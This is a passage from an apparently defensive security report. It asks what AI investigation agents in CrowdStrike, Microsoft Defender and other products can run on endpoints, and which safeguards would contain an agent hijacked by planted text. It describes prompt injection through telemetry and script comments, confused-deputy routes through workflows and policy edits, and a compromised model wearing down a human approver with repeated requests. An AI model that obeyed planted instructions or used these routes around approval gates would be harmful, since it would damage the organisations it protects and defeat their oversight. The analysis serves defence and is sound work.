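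falcon-mcp offers no tools for those actions, so an agent that can use only falcon-mcp can't perform them. The danger is that the agent, or an attacker, gets hold of the credential itself. CrowdStrike's *Configuration* recommends keeping the credential in a settings file during development. A coding agent running on the same computer might be able to read that file and call CrowdStrike's API directly. Customers can avoid granting the extra power by leaving out the WRITE scope, and within the RTR module they would lose only the file listing.

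A new installation can have much less access than this. CrowdStrike's *Quick Start* suggests a minimum of two scopes, "Hosts: READ" and "Alerts: READ". A credential with only these can't open an RTR session, even if the RTR module is on.

### Tool filters in falcon-mcp

falcon-mcp loads all its modules by default. A customer can name the modules it wants, but a module that an agent needs for searching may also contain tools that change settings. CrowdStrike's *CLI Commands* describes three options that work on individual tools:

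| Option | Effect | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `--read-only` | Withholds every tool that changes the customer's Falcon tenant | Off |
| `--exclude-tools` | Withholds the tools that the customer names | None named |
| `--tools` | Adds the tools that the customer names, even from modules that are off | None named |

`--tools` limits the agent to the listed tools only if the customer uses it alone. If the customer also names modules, the agent gets everything in those modules as well.

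A tool withheld by `--read-only` or `--exclude-tools` stays unavailable even if `--tools` includes it. The server also won't start if it doesn't recognise a tool's name, so a spelling mistake can't silently leave a dangerous tool available.

An agent can apparently still read files from endpoints when its server runs with `--read-only`. One of CrowdStrike's examples combines `--read-only` with an exclusion for the tool that runs read-only RTR commands, and the exclusion would be unnecessary if `--read-only` already removed that tool. The example doesn't exclude another tool in the RTR module that runs the same commands and waits for their output, so a customer who copies the example may want to check that both are gone. The server's startup log gives the number of tools that the restrictions withheld, and its debugging mode names them.

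Dynamic mode, an option that saves space in the model's input, can also mislead administrators. According to CrowdStrike's *Dynamic Mode*, the server in this mode shows the agent only three tools: one to list the available tools, one to search them, and one to run them. The agent may seem to have very few powers, but it can use every tool that the filters allow.

A separate setting controls who can connect to the server, and by default only programs on the same computer can. If a customer opens the server to a network without setting a key, anyone who can reach it can use all its tools with the customer's Falcon credential. The server logs a warning but starts anyway.

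### The move to CrowdStrike MCP

CrowdStrike is replacing falcon-mcp with CrowdStrike MCP, a hosted product that runs inside Falcon. On the *falcon-mcp* page for version 0.20.2, from November 2026, CrowdStrike tells most teams to switch. Existing installations will keep working but will get only security fixes and updates to the software they depend on. CrowdStrike hasn't set an end date. The hosted product is available in the US-1, US-2 and EU-1 cloud regions, and customers elsewhere have to stay with falcon-mcp for now.

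In the hosted product, the customer's Falcon roles and permissions control access to tools, and Falcon's audit log records the activity. A senior responder may need to run scripts on servers, but an agent that sorts alerts for that responder probably doesn't, so it shouldn't inherit the same role by default.

CrowdStrike's list of differences between the two products doesn't mention RTR, so the hosted one probably has the same small set of commands. However, CrowdStrike plans to release new tools only in the hosted product.

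### Starting a workflow that contains a script

The limits of the RTR module don't apply to the rest of falcon-mcp, which also has a module for Fusion SOAR, Falcon's workflow engine. CrowdStrike's *Fusion SOAR* explains that workflows can start on demand, on a schedule or in response to events such as detections. An agent with the scope "Workflows: WRITE" can start the on-demand ones.

Some of those workflows may run scripts on endpoints. In its guide for app developers, CrowdStrike says that workflows can call RTR scripts that a customer has deployed in an app built with Foundry, its development kit for Falcon. One workflow can also cover many machines. CrowdStrike gives the example of a school system that wants to clear browser data and temporary files every night from all the Windows devices in its library. An agent couldn't start that workflow through falcon-mcp because it runs on a schedule,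 but a customer could build a similar one that runs on demand.

CrowdStrike's *Module Overview* lists only the workflow scopes for the Fusion SOAR module, with no RTR scope. The documentation doesn't specify whether Falcon also checks the caller's RTR permission before the script runs. If it doesn't, the workflow could become a confused deputy, running scripts for callers who lack permission to run them themselves.

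An agent with no RTR scope could then misuse a stored script's inputs, as in the haulage company's account-disabling example. The agent couldn't use the workflow to run a different script, and the company could add an approval gate before the script runs. An administrator can check whether Falcon requires the RTR permission by trying to run a harmless script through the workflow with a credential that has only the workflow scope.

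An agent that can write workflows has more freedom. CrowdStrike's *Build Falcon Fusion Workflows with Claude Code* (August 27, 2026) describes a plugin that lets a coding agent turn a plain-language description into a workflow, then import it into Falcon, release it and run it. In CrowdStrike's demonstration, going from the description to a published workflow took about eight minutes.

The plugin needs a credential with read and write access to workflows. It chooses actions from the catalogue in the customer's tenant, so a workflow could presumably include an RTR script if the catalogue has one. Before deploying a workflow, the plugin checks that the actions exist and fit together, then asks the user to confirm. It also comes with a template that requires an analyst's approval before a machine is isolated.

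These precautions are useful, but CrowdStrike doesn't describe any check on whether an action is too dangerous for an agent. The question about deployment also appears to be part of the plugin, not a rule that Falcon enforces, so an agent using the same credential without the plugin might never ask it.

The hosted CrowdStrike MCP has no Fusion SOAR module, so moving to it removes direct access to workflows. A coding agent with the plugin and its own credential would still have that access.

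### Editing the response policy

falcon-mcp can also change the policies that decide where RTR works. According to CrowdStrike's *Policies*, an agent with the necessary scopes can change a response policy's settings, turn the policy on or off, and attach it to another host group. It can also change which policy takes precedence. New policies start disabled, but the agent can enable them.

Changing a policy doesn't run anything on a machine. If an agent turned RTR back on for the haulage company's domain controllers, falcon-mcp's RTR module would let it read files there but not run scripts. But a workflow or another program with permission to run scripts might then be able to run them on machines the company had meant to protect.

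CrowdStrike lists six write scopes beside each tool that edits policies, one for each policy type, including prevention policies, which control what the sensor blocks. If an administrator grants all six so that an agent can rename a firewall policy, the agent can also edit response policies. The hosted product has separate tools for each policy type, which may make it easier to grant only what an agent needs, but agents with the right permissions can still change policies.

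Another falcon-mcp module creates a similar problem by letting an agent with "Host Groups: WRITE" permission change a group's members. Response policies apply to groups, so adding a server to a group where RTR is on could make the server reachable through RTR without any change to the policy.

### Other companies' connectors

CrowdStrike's API lets any program with the right credential run scripts, so other companies can build tools that are less restricted than CrowdStrike's own. Google's *CrowdStrike Falcon Integration*, part of the documentation for its security MCP servers, lists a "Run Script" action that runs PowerShell scripts on endpoints through Real Time Response (RTR). The caller can name a stored script or supply the text of a new one, and if it does both, the new text takes priority.

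The integration also has an "Execute Command" action, which can optionally use administrator permissions, and a "Download File" action, which copies a file from a machine. An agent with access to all three actions could do nearly everything that CrowdStrike left out of its own RTR module.

These actions work only after the customer connects Google's security automation platform to Falcon. The connection requires a Falcon API credential with the scopes for each action, and Google lists RTR permissions up to administrator level. Because the scripts run through RTR, the machine's response policy presumably also has to allow them. Every call must include a case number and the alerts it concerns, but the caller can add the names of other machines, so the case doesn't limit the action to the machine under investigation. Google's page doesn't mention an approval step, although a customer may be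 able to add one elsewhere.

Strike48's *CrowdStrike Falcon* describes another connector that can run RTR commands. Strike48 labels it "Alpha", an early version, and warns customers that it can change things in Falcon.

| Route | Falcon permission | What else must be in place | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| falcon-mcp's RTR module | "Real time response: READ" | RTR switched on for the machine | Run five read-only commands |
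| Starting a workflow through falcon-mcp | "Workflows: WRITE" | An on-demand workflow that contains an RTR script | Run that script, perhaps with its own inputs |
| Writing a workflow with the Claude Code plugin | Workflow read and write | An RTR script that workflows can call | Probably run that script in a new workflow |
| Editing policies through falcon-mcp | "Response Policies: WRITE", listed with five others | `--read-only` left off | Change where RTR works, but not run a script |
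| Google's "Run Script" | RTR scopes, up to administrator | Google's platform connected to Falcon | Run a stored script or one it has written |

### Changes that need no script

An agent can also affect endpoints through falcon-mcp without using RTR. CrowdStrike tells developers that an analyst can use an AI assistant to contain a machine, which cuts it off from the network, or to block files and other signs of an attack. Other modules can release files from quarantine or create exclusions, which make Falcon ignore certain activity. These tools need their own write scopes, and "Real Time Response" does not appear in any of them.

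One of Yovanovich's tests shows how much damage a bad blocking rule might do. The agent was investigating malware that had used `cmd.exe`, the Windows command program. In thorough runs, it recognised the program as a normal part of Windows and warned against blocking it. In a cheaper run on the same detection, the agent recommended blocking the program, which Yovanovich says would have broken `cmd.exe` on every machine in the tenant.

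That agent only made a recommendation, but an agent with the "IOC Management: WRITE" scope and the matching falcon-mcp tool can create blocking rules itself. A mistake like this could then disrupt a company's whole Windows fleet, even if the agent never opens an RTR session.

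## What do Microsoft and other vendors let AI agents run on endpoints?

The agents Microsoft documents in most detail can do less on an endpoint than CrowdStrike's five read-only commands allow. They work on data that Defender has already collected, and the strongest action Microsoft lists for them is closing an alert. Microsoft gives less detail about Perception, a newer system of agents released in November 2026 that can also act on threats. Other companies' software can do much more than the documented agents if a customer lets it run scripts through Defender's live-response API.

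### The Security Copilot agents in Defender

Security Copilot is Microsoft's AI product for security teams. It includes a chat assistant and several agents that work inside the Defender portal. Microsoft's overview of Defender agents lists four of them. *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, announced a fifth, the Security Analyst Agent.

| Agent | Identity | Access it needs | What it does |
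|---|---|---|---|
| Security Alert Triage Agent | A new agent identity or an existing user account | Read security data, manage alerts and, for email alerts, read email | Gives each alert a verdict and closes false alarms |
| Security Analyst Agent | A user works with it in a chat | Security Copilot, and data in Defender or Sentinel | Analyses the data and reports risks |
| Threat Intelligence Briefing Agent | A new agent identity or an existing user account | "Microsoft Defender for Endpoint" and "Security Reader" | Writes briefings about current threats |
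| Threat Hunting Agent | Not in the overview | Not in the overview | Turns questions into queries and explains the results |
| Dynamic Threat Detection Agent | Not in the overview; it runs as a background service | Not in the overview | Looks for attacks that other detections missed and creates alerts |

Sentinel is Microsoft's product for collecting and searching security logs. The hunting agent writes its queries in KQL, a language that can read security data but can't change anything.

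Microsoft doesn't list live response among the permissions for any of these agents. The permission name "Microsoft Defender for Endpoint" does not make clear whether it includes live response, but an agent that writes briefings would have little need for it.

The portal also offers agents from other companies, and some do more. For example, users can chat with XBOW's Pentest Analysis Agent, which can start a penetration test (an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses). A customer therefore has to check each agent's permissions separately, even if it is listed with Microsoft's own.

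Microsoft's advertising suggests that its agents have broader powers than its permission tables show. In March 2026, it announced new agents that could "execute security workflows", though the triage agent's workflow, at least, consists of sorting alerts.

### An agent that closes alerts by itself

The triage agent began as the Phishing Triage Agent, which assessed emails that employees had reported as suspicious. In March 2026, Microsoft released a preview that extended it to some alerts about user accounts and cloud systems.

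The agent starts whenever a supported alert appears. It assigns the alert to itself, examines the evidence and reaches a verdict. It closes the alert if it classifies it as a false positive, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it classifies the threat as real. It also writes an explanation, and an analyst can review the steps that led to the verdict.

To do this, the agent needs the "Alerts (manage)" permission. Even without permission to run scripts, this allows the most likely harm from a hijacked agent, a false verdict. Some of the cloud alerts concern suspicious command lines, so the evidence can include text an attacker wrote. If that text misleads the agent, the alert may close before anyone looks at it.

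Microsoft recommends creating a separate identity for the agent in Entra, the company's system for managing accounts. The setup page then lists only existing roles that include the necessary permissions, and it can also create a new role. A new role is safer because an existing one may include permissions the agent doesn't need.

An administrator can instead connect an existing user account, and the agent inherits all of that account's permissions. These could include live response if the account belongs to a senior responder. The agent has no documented tool for using live response, but it would still hold a permission it doesn't need. Microsoft advises customers who choose this option to create a dedicated account with as few permissions as possible.

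A connected account also has to keep its permissions permanently. Many organisations use Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management to give staff powerful permissions for only a few hours at a time, but Microsoft warns that the agent's user account can't work with this feature because the agent has to run in the background for long periods.

In its general description of Security Copilot, Microsoft says that agents can take limited actions, which require approval from a user or administrator. But the triage agent closes false alarms without asking about each one, so the administrator's approval must come at setup, much as it can with CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI.

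Humans have more control over what the agent learns. An analyst can correct a verdict on an email alert and explain why, but the agent uses the explanation later only if the analyst explicitly opts in. The analyst can first preview the lesson the agent would draw, and an administrator can reject it afterwards. This safeguard is better documented than any CrowdStrike describes for its agents' shared memory, but it covers only email and collaboration alerts.

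### Python that stays off the endpoint

The Security Analyst Agent can retrieve up to about 100 megabytes of data from Defender and Sentinel. It looks for connections, tests possible explanations and reports the most serious risks with supporting evidence. Microsoft presents it as replacing work that can take experienced analysts days or weeks.

The agent analyses the data with Python, which people also use for scripts on endpoints. Microsoft's examples include finding anomalies, grouping similar events and forecasting trends. These are calculations on stored data, so the agent doesn't have to run a program on an endpoint.

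An attacker might still influence the results through text in the telemetry. A flaw in the software that runs the Python could also put its host computer at risk, as the flaws in Semantic Kernel did. That computer is presumably in Microsoft's cloud rather than the customer's fleet.

### Can a Microsoft agent open a live-response session?

Microsoft's descriptions of its Security Copilot agents don't mention any that can open a live-response session or run a script on an endpoint. Its card for Copilot in Defender, which describes the product's abilities and limits, lists features such as summarising incidents, recommending responses and explaining suspicious scripts, but neither of those actions. Microsoft also tells customers to have a qualified analyst review Copilot's output before anyone acts on it, especially when containing or repairing machines.

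This is good evidence that the agents lack the tools today. But Microsoft has published no rule in these descriptions against giving the agents live response, and could add it later.

Microsoft sets a firmer limit in Entra, where it blocks agent identities from receiving many powerful roles and permissions. Microsoft's reason is that these powers, such as deleting users and changing security settings, assume a careful human administrator. The block may not cover `Machine.LiveResponse`, the permission to run scripts through Defender's API. It may not help at all if a company registers its AI product as an ordinary application instead of an agent.

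A Microsoft MCP server could also offer live response to outside agents, even if Microsoft's own agents don't use it. The descriptions of the Copilot agents don't show whether one does. Before connecting an agent to such a server, an administrator should check which tools the server provides and whether the credential includes `Machine.LiveResponse`.

### Perception's "actuators"

Microsoft announced Project Perception in July 2026 and made it generally available in November as Microsoft Perception. Its "red" agents look for ways to break in, its "blue" agents investigate attacks, and its "green" agents reduce weaknesses. Forrester's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right* describes the aim as closing security gaps "as close to autonomously as possible".

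The November release was narrower than this. *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that customers got four blue agents and the Recon Agent. The green agents, which are supposed to make repairs, don't seem to have been included.

According to Microsoft (2026), Perception's Triage Agent can reach a verdict on about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. The Attack Investigation Agent then examines the more serious cases, including what happened on endpoints, and recommends a response such as isolating a device. Customers can set both agents to start automatically, before an analyst opens the alert.

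It is harder to find out what the agents may do without an analyst. Microsoft says on its product page that "actuators" let agents act on what they find, for example by containing a threat or hardening defences. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent firm that analyses the company's products, noted in July that Microsoft officials hadn't explained how actuators would work. The examples on the product page don't show whether agents can use live response. Defender can isolate a device without opening a shell, but some ways of hardening it might require a script.

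The product page is also inconsistent about the green agents. Near the top, Microsoft says they repair and harden systems, but in the questions and answers below, it says they only recommend actions. The difference matters to a customer deciding whether to give these agents access to its servers.

Microsoft promises that Perception gives each agent as little access as possible, records every action and asks for approval before "critical actions". The company doesn't define "critical" there. In an assessment of the public preview, United Nations University says only that high-impact actions "can require" a person's approval, which suggests that the rule depends partly on how the customer sets up the system. The university adds that a user can reject a recommendation, suggest an alternative or stop the agent's session.

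TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* advises customers to start with narrow permissions and keep human approval for anything that could change protections or affect production systems. This is sensible because customers can check their own permission settings, unlike a promise of "least privilege".

### Protection that acts without asking

Another Microsoft feature, vulnerability shielding, does change the protection of machines without waiting for a person. It protects a system that has a known weakness until the organisation installs a permanent fix. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) says the feature uses AI to consider current threats and the customer's systems, then chooses the narrowest protection that would work. During an attack, it applies controls autonomously.

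The feature is still in preview, but unlike Charlotte AI's automated responses, it is on by default.

Microsoft has a reasonable argument for acting quickly. Attackers can exploit a vulnerability within hours, and Microsoft's monthly announcement for October 2026 covered a record 1,413 of them, far more than most organisations can fix at once. But a badly chosen control could interrupt a service the organisation needs.

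Microsoft doesn't describe shielding as an investigation agent or as a use of live response, so an attacker who hijacked the Triage Agent would have no obvious way to control shielding. But although the Copilot agents only make recommendations, an organisation can't assume the same of all AI in Defender.

### Why explaining a script differs from running it

In February 2026, Microsoft gave Defender's live-response library its own page and let Copilot explain the scripts stored there. Copilot describes what a script does and the risks of running it. According to amibarayev, this helps analysts understand scripts they inherited.

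Copilot only reads the script's text and writes a description, which doesn't require a session on any machine. To run the script, an analyst still has to choose a device, open a live-response session on it and have permission to use advanced commands.

Copilot may not have analysed every script in a team's library. The announcement describes the analysis as automatic, but in the manual, Microsoft tells users to open a script and select "Analyze". If the organisation has no Security Copilot licence, analysts can read a script but won't get an explanation of it.

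Copilot's analysis could still influence what runs, even if Copilot has no permission to run code. Copilot may read the comments that programmers write in scripts to explain the code. Someone with access to the library could add a comment that misleads Copilot into describing a harmful script as safe. If an analyst trusted that description and ran the script, it would have full control of a Windows machine.

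This attack is possible but has not been reported, and the attacker would first need permission to upload scripts. The same attacker could also mislead an analyst with a harmless-sounding file name. The risk from Copilot is greatest if analysts stop reading scripts because a summary is available.

Copilot's description of a script can be correct but incomplete, because some scripts take parameters whose values the responder chooses later, during the session. The description also no longer applies if somebody replaces the script. The library page shows who last updated each file and when.

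Defender's audit log also records uploads, downloads and deletions, but groups them under the activity name "Run live response session", so a reviewer looking only for library changes could easily miss them.

### How another company's software runs scripts through Defender

The limits on Microsoft's own agents don't apply to software that connects through Defender's API. Akto, which uses live response to install its controls for AI tools, documents the connection in unusual detail.

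An administrator first registers Akto's connector as an application in Entra and gives it four permissions:

- `AdvancedQuery.Read.All`, to search telemetry
- `Machine.ReadWrite.All`, to list devices and download the results of commands
- `Library.Manage`, to upload scripts
- `Machine.LiveResponse`, to run them

The software then connects with the application's own identifier and secret. Nobody has to be signed in.

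In Akto's console, a user selects the devices, then uploads a script or picks one from the library. The user can add parameters before clicking "Run on Selected Devices". Defender runs the script on one device after another.

Akto doesn't describe a language model taking part in this process, so the user's click serves as approval. But the click happens in Akto's software, and Defender receives only a request with a valid credential. If another company let a model send the same request as a tool call, Defender would also carry it out, because its API has no separate rule for requests that a model chose. The customer would have to rely on that company to ask for approval.

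A connection like this can also weaken settings that protect the rest of the fleet. Akto advises customers to allow unsigned scripts if their own scripts aren't signed, and to raise the automatic-repair level for device groups that would otherwise reject live-response calls. Allowing unsigned scripts for Akto also allows them for human responders and any other connected program.

Akto's instructions suggest that Defender may restrict programs more than other descriptions imply. Akto tells organisations that use Defender's role-based access to give the application a role limited to particular device groups. If Defender enforces that limit, the haulage company could confine a program to 300 machines even without a signed-in user. The company should test this on a machine outside the group before relying on it.

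Akto reports that Microsoft now requires `Machine.ReadWrite.All` to download the results of live-response commands, so `Machine.Read.All` may no longer be enough to collect files from someone else's session.

Dunne's *Execute a script on an endpoint with Microsoft Defender Live Response* provides a ready-made workflow for Tines, a product that automates security work, so customers don't need to write their own connection. The workflow can run a stored script or upload a new one, and customers can adapt it after importing it. An investigation agent with permission to start the workflow could run scripts in Defender without holding a Defender credential. Whether the agent could choose the script and the machine would depend on how the customer had adapted the workflow.

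Independent AI investigation products may need much less access. Radiant Security makes software that investigates alerts from other companies' platforms, and its connector also uses an application registered in Entra. Radiant Security's *Add Microsoft Defender Permissions* describes the connector's purpose as collecting endpoint events, alerts, actions and activity, which are all read operations. Customers can check the permissions on the application's page in Entra. If they include `Machine.LiveResponse`, the product can run scripts, regardless of how its maker describes it.

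### Palo Alto's two classes of script

Palo Alto Networks' Cortex XSIAM security platform can run Python scripts on endpoints. The "agent" in its "Agent Script Library" is the company's endpoint sensor, not an AI agent. The library's permissions are still useful for limiting an AI agent, because they distinguish between scripts by how much harm they could do.

Palo Alto Networks' *Agent Scripts Library permissions* separates "standard" scripts, for tasks such as collecting data and retrieving logs, from "high-risk" scripts, which can change files, stop processes or edit the registry. An administrator can let a role run standard scripts without letting it run high-risk ones. A third permission covers creating, editing and deleting scripts.

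With Palo Alto's permissions, the haulage company could let an agent run a script that collects event logs but not the one that disables accounts. Falcon and Defender don't offer this choice.

The division works only if scripts are labelled correctly, because anyone with the lower permission can run a dangerous script that somebody has marked as standard. Palo Alto reduces this risk by letting users edit only scripts created in their own organisation. They can view or copy the scripts in Palo Alto's ready-made packages, but not change them.

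Palo Alto also says that teams often use Live Terminal, its hands-on remote session, together with scripts, and recommends granting both. That makes sense for an experienced responder, but giving both to an AI agent would probably defeat the purpose of the two classes, since the agent could use a remote session to make changes that the standard scripts don't.

Palo Alto wrote its examples for human roles. It recommends letting junior analysts see the scripts and their results but not run them, which would also be a cautious starting point for an agent. The permissions don't include an approval step, so a user or agent whose role allows high-risk scripts can run them without asking each time. A customer who wants an agent to wait for consent would have to set that up elsewhere.

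### Elastic's library privilege

Elastic's endpoint product, Elastic Defend, has a `runscript` response action that runs scripts from a central library. Elastic's *Script library* specifies that users need the "Elastic Defend Scripts Management" privilege to open the library, where they can upload, edit and delete scripts.

An AI agent that investigates alerts has no need for this privilege, which carries the same risk of replaced scripts as Defender's library.

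### The vendors compared

The table lists the greatest powers that each company documents for an AI agent or for software that could include one. Palo Alto and Elastic describe permissions for users, so their rows show what an agent could do if a customer gave it the same permissions.

| Vendor and product | Highest endpoint power | Default | Where the limit is enforced | Date of document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
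| CrowdStrike, falcon-mcp | Five read-only commands directly; stored scripts through a workflow | Nothing until the customer grants the scopes | API scopes, the server's tools and the response policy | November 2026 |
| Microsoft, Security Copilot agents | None documented; the triage agent can close alerts | Triage agent off until an administrator sets it up | Defender permissions and the agent's tools | May 2026 |
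| Microsoft, Perception | Containing threats and hardening defences; live response not mentioned | Approval before "critical actions" (marketing statement) | Agent permissions and approval settings | November 2026 |
| Microsoft, vulnerability shielding | Temporary protective controls, without approval during an attack | On, in preview | Inside Defender | November 2026 |
| Akto, through Defender's API | Running a stored or newly uploaded script; a person clicks "Run" | Nothing until an administrator consents | Application permissions, Defender settings and perhaps device groups | Undated |
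| Tines, through Defender's API | Running a stored or newly uploaded script | Nothing until the customer imports and connects the workflow | Application permissions and the workflow's design | Undated |
| Radiant Security, through Defender's API | Reading events and alerts, unless its permissions include more | Nothing until an administrator grants permissions | Application permissions | Undated |
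| Palo Alto Networks, Cortex XSIAM | Standard or high-risk scripts | Depends on the role | Role permissions and each script's label | Undated |
| Elastic, Elastic Defend | Library scripts through `runscript` | Depends on the user's privileges | User privileges | Undated |

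## Which safeguards would contain a hijacked agent, and what do they cost?

The main reason to let an agent act on a machine, as well as read from it, is that attackers can move faster than a person can open an alert. Several safeguards limit what an attacker could do by hijacking the agent, but each also delays or prevents some legitimate work.

### The case for letting agents run scripts

According to CrowdStrike (2026), criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine to another, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. In one break-in, data was leaving within four minutes. An analyst who reaches an alert after ten minutes would be in time for the average attack but too late for either of the fast ones.

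There are also too few analysts. CrowdStrike's *Charlotte AI* states that AI agents trigger 2.5 times more detection leads than people do, and argues that companies can't hire fast enough to keep up.

Some evidence disappears before analysts can examine it, because computers lose the contents of their memory when they shut down and attackers delete files. One criminal group used AI-generated scripts to erase forensic evidence, according to CrowdStrike's threat report. An agent that copies a laptop's memory overnight may save evidence that would be gone by the time analysts arrive.

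These are good reasons to let an agent act, but it doesn't need permission to run arbitrary scripts. It can use the built-in isolation action to stop an attacker from moving to a second machine, and it can save evidence with a script the team wrote in advance. Even an agent may be unable to act within 27 seconds, because it has to call its model several times first. In an average attack, a person has time to approve a script if someone is on duty.

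CrowdStrike also advertises triage accuracy of more than 98%, but that figure measures how often the agent agrees with the company's own analysts, not how well it resists manipulation. An attacker may need to fool the agent only once, yet if planted text fooled it in ten of 10,000 detections, its score would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point.

### The case against

If an agent can run scripts, an attacker on a haulage clerk's laptop may be able to use the agent to reach machines that the clerk can't. Because the agent works quickly, the attacker could run a script on thousands of machines before anyone read the first log entry.

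*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That rules out running scripts on a payroll server. In one hypothetical example from the guidance, an organisation gives an agent that installs updates broad write access to its computers' file systems. A malicious insider asks the agent to patch every endpoint and clear the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider isn't in the privileged IT group.

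Denying agents all execution rights is also risky, because if nobody answers an alert and the attacker reaches a domain controller without hijacking an agent, the company still loses its network. The Australian Signals Directorate (July 2026) called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders, but still asked for minimal permissions and human approval of high-impact actions.

The disagreement is partly about how often each kind of loss happens. Fast break-ins are common, while no hijacking of an agent with live response is publicly known. That favours giving agents some power to act now, though hijackings could come to light as more companies use such agents.

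### Seven safeguards on the clerk's laptop

The table covers the case where the agent has read planted text on the clerk's laptop and is following the instructions in it. The numbers in the third and fifth rows are examples.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it misses | What it slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate before each change | A script on the payroll server, if the analyst notices the wrong machine | A harmful script that looks routine | Every repair, especially at night |
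| Stored scripts with fixed inputs | New code written by the agent | An approved script on the wrong machine | Responses that need a new script |
| Cap of five machines an hour | Loss of the whole fleet | Damage to five well-chosen machines | Cleaning up a real outbreak |
| No access to domain controllers | Direct control of the Windows network | Administrators' laptops and the backup server | Investigating an attack on a domain controller |
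| Script permission that lasts 15 minutes | Use of that permission at other times | Planted text that the agent obeys within the 15 minutes | The start of each repair |
| Credential that can't run scripts | Scripts, even if the agent gets around its tool list | Reading and leaking data | Repairs, which a person has to run |
| Separate models for reading and acting | Actions that planted text tries to add | Wrong answers about what a file contains | Investigations that change direction |

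None of these safeguards prevents a false verdict, which is probably the most likely harm. A company can bar the agent from closing alerts, or have analysts recheck some of the alerts it closes. If they recheck 5% at random, they have a 5% chance of catching any given false verdict and a 64% chance of catching at least one of 20.

### What approvers notice

People often miss what they are approving. Eykholt and colleagues tested a GitHub assistant whose developers had argued that a project owner who labelled a bug report for the agent was consenting to everything it then did. The testers had hidden their instructions from the owner, and they concluded that user approval "is not a reliable security boundary".

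That owner approved a task before the agent had chosen any action, so the result is strong evidence against approving an agent's actions once, at setup, as CrowdStrike and Microsoft customers can. It is weaker evidence against requiring approval just before a script runs, when the analyst can see the script and the machine's name.

A late gate works only if the analyst understands the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that flaws in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including a few of those 80, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. All these reports describe failures, so they don't show how often a reviewer prevents one.

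For the clerk's laptop, a useful request would show the full script, the machine, the alert that led to it, and whether anyone can undo the change.

Reviewers also get tired. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer about five approval requests a day with one that sends about 500. By the 300th harmless request, the second system's reviewer may be approving everything, even though that system seems safer.

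Suppose the haulage company's agent handles 1,000 alerts a day and makes six tool calls for each. Requiring an analyst to approve every call would produce 6,000 requests a day. If only one alert in 20 leads to a change on a machine, requiring approval only for changes would produce 50. At three minutes each, those would still take two and a half hours of an analyst's day.

A hijacked agent can also keep submitting harmful requests until an analyst approves one. If the analyst catches nine out of ten, and each decision is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 65% after ten requests and 88% after 20. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulated a fully compromised model with human review as the main barrier. The model eventually carried out a severe action in every run when the reviewer tired over time, and in 93%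 of runs even when the reviewer did not. The reviewer's behavior was assumed, not measured in real people.

Their remedy is an approval budget, which makes the software refuse all further requests after a fixed number in one investigation. With a budget of three, the chance in the haulage example falls to 27%. But a complicated, genuine repair may run out of requests, in which case a person has to take over.

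The company should also decide in advance which actions need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say designers or operators should make this decision, not the agent. If the agent decided, planted text could persuade it that an action is too minor to need approval.

### When an AI agent advises the approver

Microsoft Intune's Multi Admin Approval requires a second administrator to approve sensitive changes, and another AI agent, the Change Review Agent, gives that administrator a recommendation about PowerShell scripts. In MSEndpointMgr's *Security Copilot Agents in the Intune Admin Center*, Ben Whitmore tested the agent with a script that tried to delete items from the main Windows folder.

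The agent rated the script as medium risk and asked for more information. Whitmore concluded that it probably relied on signals such as the user's account risk and did little analysis of the script itself. ChatGPT identified the same script as dangerous, so the weakness seems to lie in the agent's design rather than in language models generally. The test covered only one script and a preview version of the agent. A human administrator still had the final decision, but a tired one might see the medium rating and approve the script.

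A hijacked investigation agent would send requests from a trusted account with a long history of approvals, so a reviewer that relies on account history would find little wrong with them.

The government guidance suggests having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and having a person approve them as well when the stakes are high. A second agent adds little protection if it uses the same model and reads the same planted file. It would be more independent if it used a different model and saw only the proposed script, the machine and the alert's category.

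### Fixing the script and its inputs

A company can avoid reviewing new scripts in a hurry by limiting the agent to stored ones. Some ready-made designs don't set this limit. Tines' *Run CrowdStrike Real Time Response commands on a host* is a starting prompt for building a workflow that accepts a machine's identifier and any RTR command or script. This flexibility is convenient for a human responder, but a hijacked agent could use it to choose both the machine and the code. The prompt calls for approval of "high-impact commands" but doesn't define them.

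A list of permitted commands isn't a good substitute for stored scripts. The GitHub assistant's developers left commands they considered dangerous off its list, but Eykholt and colleagues found that several permitted commands could start other programs. An agent that runs a stored script with fixed contents can't choose which commands the script runs.

The inputs need limits too. Aljumaily and colleagues built 33 harmful variants of tool calls and checked how many would pass four kinds of control. The haulage company's script for disabling accounts shows what each control might look like.

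| Control | Possible version for the account script | Harmful variants that passed, out of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only listed tools | The agent may use the script | 27 |
| Simple checks on inputs | The input must look like an account name | 18 |
| Stricter checks on inputs | The account must not be on a protected list | 6 |
| Permission tied to the task | The account must be the one named in the alert | 1 |

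The account examples are only illustrations, because the experiment used other tools, such as email and file deletion. The difference between the first and last rows still matters a great deal. The weakest of the four controls was choosing which tools an agent may use, which most products let customers do.

Aljumaily and colleagues also tested the strictest control with two small open models, which are weak by current standards. The models attempted the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of trials, and the control let through 1.3% and 7.7%. These trials used attacks fixed in advance. In a simulation, an attacker who adapted to the control over up to 25 attempts succeeded 8% of the time. Most of what got past the control in the simulations was permitted actions with false content, such as an untrue report. Stricter checks can't prevent that, for the same reason they can't prevent a false verdict.

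With the strictest control, the simulated agent still completed 98% of its legitimate tasks. But the test included only 13 kinds of task, and a security team's work is much less predictable. Somebody also has to write, review and update each script.

### Limits on machines and on credentials

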